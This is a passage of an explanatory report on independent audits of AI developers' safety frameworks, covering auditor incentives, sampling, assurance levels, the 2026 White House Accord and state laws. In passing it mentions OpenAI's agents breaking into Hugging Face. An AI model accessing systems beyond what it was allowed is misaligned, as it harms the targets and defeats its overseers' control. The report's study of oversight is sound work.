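The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. The best clue is that the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped when accuracy pay began. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges re-checked one of their readings there.

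Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Randomly assigning auditors would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. A fixed fee would not help much if plants could still pick a lenient auditor. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because it would win them customers.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate drops to 0.11 if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped, because a few plants under the old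 system were extremely dirty. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

The reform reduced pollution, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions a lot but remained above the limit, so counting only compliant plants would have made the reform look like a failure.

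Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit. In terms of the model used earlier, honest audits raised the chance of detection (p) for every plant, but the loss (L) was large only for the worst polluters, which cleaned up while the others mostly carried on as before.

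Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they call these numbers "far from definitive". The trial lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. Under both systems, around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, so a plant that wanted to hide its pollution could still skip the audit and risk the penalty.

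According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the results convinced the regulator to follow the recommendation to assign auditors at random and pay them a fee set in advance.

### What auditors report about supplier factories

Many international brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. These audits can miss obvious dangers. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

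*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

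Nobody re-checked these factories, so the true number of violations is unknown. A supplier that volunteers to pay for an audit may run a better factory, and a returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory has fixed them. Short and colleagues think it more likely that returning auditors look for the same things as last time and become friendly with the managers. The evidence from Gujarat makes the finding about who pays more believable, because the colleges' measurements there showed that auditors who depended on the plants for work were hiding violations.

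The finding about training points to a problem that rules about who pays the auditor would not fix, because an honest auditor can still miss violations. Managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that auditors learn from experience how to detect child labour even when no children are in the factory on the day of the visit.

### Confidential peer review at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies feared that another accident at any plant could shut down every plant, and by the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety across the industry. INPO sends its own staff and engineers from other companies to each plant about every two years. They watch the operators at work, review how the managers run the plant, and give it a rating.

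INPO keeps its ratings and reports confidential, which encourages employees to be open about problems. But companies still have reasons to care about a bad review. INPO presents the ratings at an annual meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business an accident would ruin. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency with its own inspectors, can also order a plant to close. INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, according to King and Lenox. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

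The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer review relied on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the company made major changes only after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior management was to blame, and the chairman and president soon left.

King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. But every American nuclear company belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so INPO can explain only part of the improvement.

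Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither the peer reviewers nor government inspectors had caught it in time.

### Why some of these checks worked

Companies improved most clearly where a bad finding could have serious consequences. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the NRC could close a reactor. Responsible Care could only embarrass its members, and they did no better than other companies. King similarly reports in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes combine clear, impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

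Strong evidence shows that who pays an auditor affects its independence, but whether the company can replace the auditor matters at least as much. Nuclear companies fund INPO through membership fees but cannot respond to a bad rating by hiring a more lenient reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat could under the old system.

ISO 14001 is a partial exception, because plants choose and pay their own auditors but still seem to comply better. One possible reason is that a management system helps a plant find its own mistakes, even if the auditor is lenient. Client-paid audits may therefore help companies that want to improve but do little to protect outsiders from those that don't.

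Auditors also need someone to check them. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated the auditors' pollution measurements, and at nuclear plants government inspectors carry out their own inspections alongside the peer reviews. Nobody routinely checked the audits of the supplier factories, which is one reason those audits are hard to interpret.

### What may not carry over to AI

Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because the trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of fairly similar plants. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and few outside organisations can test them. An evaluator would also need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning is expensive, as in financial auditing, an auditor should stay with a client for more than a year. However, Short and colleagues found that auditors report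 fewer violations when they return to the same factory, so a long assignment might make an AI evaluator better informed but also more lenient.

Cooperation may be easier in an industry with few companies, because each can see what the others do and has a large stake in the industry's reputation. This probably helped INPO. But nuclear companies at the time were mostly regional monopolies that sold power at regulated prices, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. AI companies compete directly, and a reviewer from a rival could learn commercially valuable secrets. Competition law also often limits how far members of an industry can punish one another, which King and Lenox cite as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

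The speed of change in AI may be a bigger difficulty. A dust reading has a fixed limit, and a college could measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, and experts may not agree on what a test result means, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge. A different result from a second evaluator would not show that the first had been dishonest. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore be hard to do fairly, and it could reward them for agreeing with each other.

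Automatic measurement might make the choice of auditor less important. Nicholas Ryan, one of the Gujarat trial's researchers, said in Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited* that the trial's lessons probably mattered less in the United States, where automated equipment often measures emissions. AI companies' computers also automatically record training runs and test results. But the companies control those records, so an auditor would still need a way to check that they were complete and unaltered.

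## How would an independent check of an AI company's commitments work?

A reviewer has to settle what would count as breaking a promise before asking for records, interviewing staff or testing a model. Homewood and colleagues describe how to do this in reviews that a company commissions voluntarily. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader audit. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. Such an audit would combine a compliance review with part of an adequacy review. Both papers have contributors from organisations that could carry out these checks, such as METR, so some contributors have an interest in seeing the field grow.

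### Turning a promise into controls

One rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good example because it includes a deadline. If the company decides that a model it uses only internally poses significant extra risk, it has 30 days to explain publicly how the model changes the risks.

To check a rule like this, Homewood and colleagues suggest writing down an objective, which is the outcome that must hold if the company is to keep its promise. Under the objective, the company or a firm it hires lists controls, which are policies, procedures or technical measures that are either in place or not. Here the objective is that the public learns about the extra risk within 30 days. The controls in this table are invented for illustration:

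| Control | Evidence | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a dated list of all models its staff use internally | The list; logs of the models that ran on the company's computers | A model is in the logs but not on the list |
| A named official records whether each model poses significant extra risk, with the date and reasons | Decision memos and emails; an interview with the official | There is no dated decision |
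| The official saw all the relevant test results before deciding | The original results; access to the model to repeat some tests | The memo omits a worrying result |
| The company publishes its explanation within 30 days of deciding that there is significant extra risk | The memo; the company's website | The explanation is missing or late |

Only the control on publication comes directly from the rule. The other controls are necessary because a reviewer cannot count 30 days from an undated decision and will not look for a decision about an unlisted model.

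The example also exposes a weakness in the rule. The 30 days start when the company makes its decision, so a company can postpone the deadline indefinitely by putting off the decision. A reviewer could add a control requiring a decision within two weeks of a model's first internal use. But unless the policy contains such a deadline, the reviewer would be adding to the promise, and the company could fairly object to a failing mark. It would be better to judge the company on the rule as written and report the weakness separately, as a question of adequacy.

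Some promises cannot be turned into controls. In Seoul, companies agreed to share information with their home governments "as appropriate" when they could not publish it. Suppose a company tests a model, gets a worrying result and tells its government nothing. The company can say that sharing the result was not appropriate, and the reviewer has no standard for disagreeing. If the company had shared everything, the reviewer could not be sure that the promise had required it to. Nobody can determine compliance in either case, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should be free to report this. A reviewer could reach a clear verdict on a promise to share any result above a stated danger threshold within 14 days.

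The word "may" causes a similar problem. A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with rules that specify when the company must consult an expert.

A reviewer could skip the controls and grade each sentence of the framework directly. This is cheaper, and readers can easily match the grades to the text, but two reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same facts. Alternatively, a reviewer could use a five-step scale to rate how well developed a company's procedures are. A company that promised to forecast when its models will reach danger thresholds would be at the bottom of the scale if it rarely made forecasts, and in the middle if it made them consistently and used them in its decisions. Homewood and colleagues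 think this is more than a compliance review needs, because the company would have to define several levels of performance when only one counts as compliance.

A company can pass every control and still miss the objective. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that has promised to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. Their sample controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The staff could do all of this and still overlook an error in the argument. A company that writes its own controls may also choose ones it already meets. The reviewer should therefore first ask whether meeting every control would achieve the objective.

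### What the reviewer would see

Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four groups. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports, approval emails and instructions for staff. Operational evidence comes from interviews, meetings and watching people work. Technical evidence comes from system logs, original test results and the models themselves.

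For the 30-day rule, structural evidence would show who is supposed to make the decision, and procedural evidence would show when that person made it. The reviewer would need interviews to learn whether managers had pressed for a convenient answer, and logs to learn whether anyone had left a model off the list.

Reviewers need to examine more than policies and charts. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the New York Times reported OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A reviewer would not have learned of those concerns from the company's framework alone, but might have by interviewing staff or reading internal messages.

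President Trump has raised a different doubt about outside checks, telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is a serious problem for an adequacy review, in which the reviewer has to judge how dangerous a model is. It matters less for a compliance review, because a reviewer does not need to understand how a model works to see that a company ran its tests after the release instead of before.

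Leaks are a more serious objection, since a reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at publicly traded firms between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions that other sensitive industries already use. The company can vet the reviewers, give each only the files they need, record which files they open and make them read the most sensitive ones in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to hand over, but if the company runs that system, the reviewer has to trust the summary. Banks and cloud computing firms routinely let private firms review their security, so the risk is probably manageable for documents and logs. It is harder to manage for model weights, and Homewood and colleagues say that safe access to them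 requires further technical progress.

Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation from managers, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would lose value if a bad finding delayed a release. The company's lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a report showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help with employees' fears, but would do little about the financial incentive for shareholding employees to stay quiet.

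### Who chooses the sample

A large company has more records than a reviewer can read, so Homewood and colleagues suggest testing a random set of the controls under each objective. The same method works for records. Suppose a company has made 20 releases and broke a testing rule in 4 of them. The reviewer does not know this and examines 5 releases at random. The chance that the first one is clean is 16 in 20. If it is, 15 of the remaining 19 are clean, and so on. The chance that all five are clean is

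16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 0.28

The reviewer therefore has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one breach. Examining 10 releases raises the chance to 96 percent.

Now suppose the company chooses which releases the reviewer sees. If it picks only from the 16 that followed the rule, the chance of detecting a breach falls to zero, even in a sample of 16. The reviewer could still truthfully report that every release in the sample followed the rule.

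A company can also spoil a random sample in less obvious ways. If it learns in advance which releases the reviewer has picked, it can tidy up their records. If it supplies the list of releases and leaves off the four bad ones, the reviewer's random sample will come only from the 16 clean ones. The reviewer should therefore keep the choice secret until the last moment and check the list against other sources, such as public announcements and computer logs.

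The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of five drops from 72 to 43 percent. The reviewer's training and technical access therefore matter as well as the sample size.

Random sampling usually finds common failures but often misses rare ones. If only one of the 20 releases broke the rule, a sample of five would have a 25 percent chance of including it. If breaking a rule could be catastrophic, the reviewer should check all 20 releases. Sampling is more useful for large sets of records, such as thousands of requests for access to model weights. If 1 percent of those requests broke a rule, a reviewer would need a random sample of about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

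### Who does the review and who pays

No single kind of organisation has all the skills needed. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds, and some of their ratings appear below. The Big Four are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. AI evaluation organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, test advanced models, while AI audit firms mostly check businesses that use AI in their products.

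| Reviewer | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation organisations | High | Low | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

These are the authors' judgements from 2025, and the evaluation organisations may have gained experience since. One solution is for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire an evaluation organisation for the technical parts. Homewood and colleagues favour this for companies that want more than a minimal check, although it is more expensive and can make it unclear who is responsible for the verdict.

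The combination can also create a conflict of interest. Homewood and colleagues advise companies to avoid reviewers that sell them other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. But the organisations that know the most about advanced models often already test them for the companies. One solution would be to hire an evaluation organisation that has not worked on the models under review, if one is available.

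Even a reviewer with no other business with the company depends on it for the fee. In Gujarat, where plants hired and paid their own auditors, the auditors often made up their readings. Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors also want to protect their reputations, and that companies tend to look for auditors with good ones. But reputation helps only if someone eventually discovers a false report, which is less likely when the evidence is secret. A small evaluation organisation may be under more pressure than a big accounting firm, because a single AI company can provide much of its income.

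Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and companies to use standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor would face a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. A separate body would check the auditors, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

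These safeguards will be hard to apply while there are so few qualified auditors. A company cannot easily rotate between auditors if only two or three can do the work, and an oversight body will hesitate to ban one of them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialisms, and admit that the field has to grow quickly without lowering its standards. Accountants have begun to move into the area. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the American accountants' professional body AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a standard examination of a business's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

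Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. The fee would hardly matter to a company worth a trillion dollars, though senior engineers and lawyers would have to spend time on the review. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and doing an internal review first, so that the company can fix simple problems cheaply. A small developer may still find a full review too expensive. Brundage and colleagues also worry that if only responsible companies pay for audits, those companies will be at a disadvantage.

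### Timing, publication and delay

A company that can choose when it is reviewed may wait until its records look good. Annual reviews prevent this, but staff may behave better just before each visit, and a lot can change between visits. A company could instead commit to a review whenever it plans a major release or has a serious incident. Homewood and colleagues point out that staff would then behave best when the risk is highest. Companies are likely to resist because such a review could delay the release.

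Audit results also go out of date, because an AI company may change its model, software or safeguards within days of an auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. An auditor might conclude, for example, that a company's filter for dangerous biological questions worked on a particular version of a model. That conclusion would expire when the company replaced the filter. Slow-changing matters, such as who has the authority to stop a release, would need a thorough review only occasionally, while automated tests could check the filter continuously.

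After the review, the company can keep it secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the secrets removed. Secrecy may make staff more open, as it does in the nuclear industry's peer reviews, but it gives outsiders no assurance. An announcement without the result is hardly better, because a company that failed could make the same announcement. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could publish the overall result and give governments and large customers a fuller account in confidence. The public version should at least name the reviewer and describe what evidence it saw and what it left out.

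Those details are also the best answer to the objection that reviews give false comfort. An honest review of one narrow question can mislead people who read it as approval of the whole company. For instance, if an auditor has tested only a company's chatbot, readers can infer little from the result about a more powerful model that the company uses internally.

A review changes more if a bad finding delays something the company wants to do. The company could promise not to train or release certain models until it has fixed every failure the review finds, or only those in key areas, or it could make no such promise. Delaying a release because one document was a day late would be excessive, and staff would soon resent the reviews. But a company that skipped its tests for biological risk should not release the model until it has run them. Before the review, nobody knows which release will be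 affected, so that is a sensible time to decide which failures are serious enough to cause a delay.

In the version of the check that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company could decide where it falls short by picking the findings it agrees with. A company in a hurry to release a model could then reject a finding that would hold up the release. Reviewers can be wrong, so the company needs some way to appeal, but someone other than the managers responsible for the release should decide the appeal.

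Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into packages. In the smallest, an accounting firm reads high-level documents, the company announces that the review happened, and the company delays nothing, whatever the outcome. They think a leading company could manage this as its first review. It might be useful practice, but outsiders would learn almost nothing. A middle package adds an evaluation organisation, internal records, staff interviews and simple controls. The company publishes the overall result, repeats the review every year and holds back certain actions until it has fixed failures in a few key areas. They think leading companies could manage this too, and it would give outsiders good reason to trust the result.

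### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies:

| Level | What the audit offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | An assessment of risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
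| AAL-3 | More direct checks and fewer assumptions than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For the 30-day rule, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of internal models and check the decision about one of them. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the list with computer logs and interview the staff who use the models. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to be sure that the company had not altered the logs or run a model on undisclosed computers. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make it possible.

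The audits feasible now can therefore catch careless companies more easily than dishonest ones. They are still quite useful, because a company may not be trying to hide missed deadlines, incomplete tests or forgotten procedures, and may not have noticed some of them. But a government should be wary of relying on an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit to confirm that a company has stopped training a valuable model, because a company that wanted to continue would have a strong reason to deceive the auditor.

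### Checks carried out so far

Most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When companies allow more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. The companies can also influence what the assessor examines and publishes. These contracts make it hard to compare one assessment with another.

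Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission compliance reviews. Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Security audits show that companies can let outsiders examine sensitive systems, but they do not cover most of what a safety framework contains, such as whether the company tested a model for biological risk before releasing it.

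Governments test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems that developers then fixed. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by the business writer Goryachev (2026), adds that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its release, and that the White House reviewed the scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August.

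These tests can show that a model is dangerous or that a company's own results are wrong, but not whether the company followed its framework, because a careless company may still produce a model that passes. Testing before public release also comes too late to prevent harm the model causes during training or internal use.

METR's investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 tried to establish what happened in a known incident, whereas a compliance review also looks for broken rules that have not yet caused harm.

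The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit in September could come closest to continuous checking. Someone who works inside a company with an employee's access can notice when staff stop following a procedure. They can also attend meetings and hear casual conversations, which Homewood and colleagues count as operational evidence and which an annual visitor would mostly miss. An embedded evaluator would be there, too, when managers considered a pause and decided against it.

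An evaluator who stays at one company indefinitely may become lenient, as auditors who returned to the same supplier factories may have done, so the company would probably need to rotate its evaluators. Their freedom to report what they find matters even more, because an evaluator who sees everything but needs the company's permission to publish gives outsiders little more assurance than an employee would.

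### The White House Accord

The most prominent promise of outside checks is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a one-page document that sets out four layers of controls and audits. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | What counts as a "robust" control |
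| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent the team is from the people building the models |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what methods they use and what they may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

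Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The layers make sense, since listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. An outside auditor might find a problem that the internal team missed or hid, and the committee could then order managers to fix it.

The controls would be hard to grade. Companies must, for example, ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents would clearly have broken that promise when they broke into Hugging Face, had it been in force. But an auditor is supposed to find weaknesses before a break-in. To make that possible, the company would have to specify which systems a model may reach, what blocks its access to the others and who is alerted when it tries to reach them. The Accord leaves each company to write those controls.

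The accord also sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervision and creates no government certification, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Desai argues that two companies could meet the same promise with audits of very different quality, because the text does not say who may carry out an audit or what independence requires. She is the chief executive of Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance and could benefit from the qualifications and accreditation she recommends. Readers can, however, check the text themselves to confirm that it lacks these definitions.

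The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this freedom as a strength. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, it argues that companies can choose a knowledgeable auditor without the drawbacks of government licensing, and that rules can change as the technology does. It adds that audits could later help courts tell a reckless company from an unlucky one. Licensing could make the shortage of auditors worse, but a company that is free to choose its auditor can also choose a lenient one. The signatories could reduce this risk without licensing, for example by letting an outside body choose from a list of auditors that all the signatories had approved.

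Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. The text does not provide for companies to review one another, although Trump told reporters that they would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Together, the signatories have only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings carry some legal risk, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, as Crowell & Moring note.

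The original text set no deadlines. On 3 December, officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies and announced dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. A missed deadline for hiring an auditor would be easy to spot if companies named their auditors, but the announcement does not require them to.

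The order of these deadlines could create a conflict of interest. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. They could use that month to agree on access and scope. But if the company asks the auditor to help design the controls, the auditor will later have to judge its own work, one of the conflicts Desai describes.

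## What does legal backing add to a voluntary framework?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies still write the frameworks, so these laws mostly turn a company's own promises into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised. The laws also differ in whether an outsider has to check the company and in the penalties for a breach.

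### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

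SB 53 requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. Companies had promised in Seoul to adhere to their frameworks, and SB 53 makes adherence a legal requirement.

A large developer can violate SB 53 in four ways:

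- It fails to publish or submit a required document.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It fails to comply with its own framework.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

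The ban on false statements makes companies' accounts of their own conduct more credible. When researchers scored the White House commitments, they had to take such accounts on trust. A large developer that lies about following its framework now risks a penalty, although someone still has to discover the lie.

SB 53 does not require an audit. A company's framework has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but that approach could give them a very limited role. The attorney general therefore depends on published documents, incident reports and employees. The law bars companies from retaliating against staff who report a violation or a serious danger, and it lets those staff sue if a company retaliates. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees keep California's general whistleblower protections.

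State officials also receive information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal models. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state may therefore learn that a company has broken a promise without its customers finding out.

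### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

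The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same ten topics as SB 53, but a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles them. That gives the attorney general a better argument against a vague document. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for and which can write further rules on reporting and publication. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and can be fined $1,000 for each day it fails to do so. The act does not require an independent audit.

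Illinois requires audits under Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. Advocates had also wanted mandatory audits in the California and New York laws, but lawmakers dropped them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

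The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The law therefore makes a compliance review compulsory, but doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework is adequate.

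The auditor must have access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read files on its premises and restrict notes and copies. The report must describe any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the auditor's conflicts of interest, and the methods and information the auditor used. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so readers will learn how much the auditor saw. Most existing assessments of AI companies do not disclose this.

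Auditor independence is the weakest part of the audit provisions. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Plants in Gujarat had the same freedom, and their auditors often invented readings. The provisions do not require anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in the Gujarat trial. The company also decides what to redact, and the copy it must send the attorney general is redacted too.

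The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits begin. That delay gives the few qualified auditors some time to train more staff.

### The EU's Code of Practice

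The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how a company can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

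Signatories must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They also submit a report on each model, normally before its release in the EU, which describes the risks they found and why they consider them acceptable. At least once a year they assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The public sees much less than the AI Office, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

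The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can treat a breach of the Code as evidence that a company has broken the Act, though the breach is not an offence in itself.

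### Two California proposals about auditors

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, one of two California bills from 2025 that dealt with AI auditors, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to assess AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and an early version of the bill gave certified companies some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would reward companies for being assessed instead of punishing them for failing an assessment. It could also lead assessors to compete for clients by being lenient, unless the attorney general was willing to withdraw approval from lax ones.

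AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register would fill a gap in the Illinois approach, which requires an auditor to be competent but lets the developer hiring the auditor judge that competence. Neither bill, in its 2025 form, would have required a developer to undergo an audit.

| Law or proposal | Duty to publish | Duty to comply | Duty to be checked | Maximum penalty |
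|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework, and a report with each new model | Yes, with the company's own framework | None | $1 million per violation |
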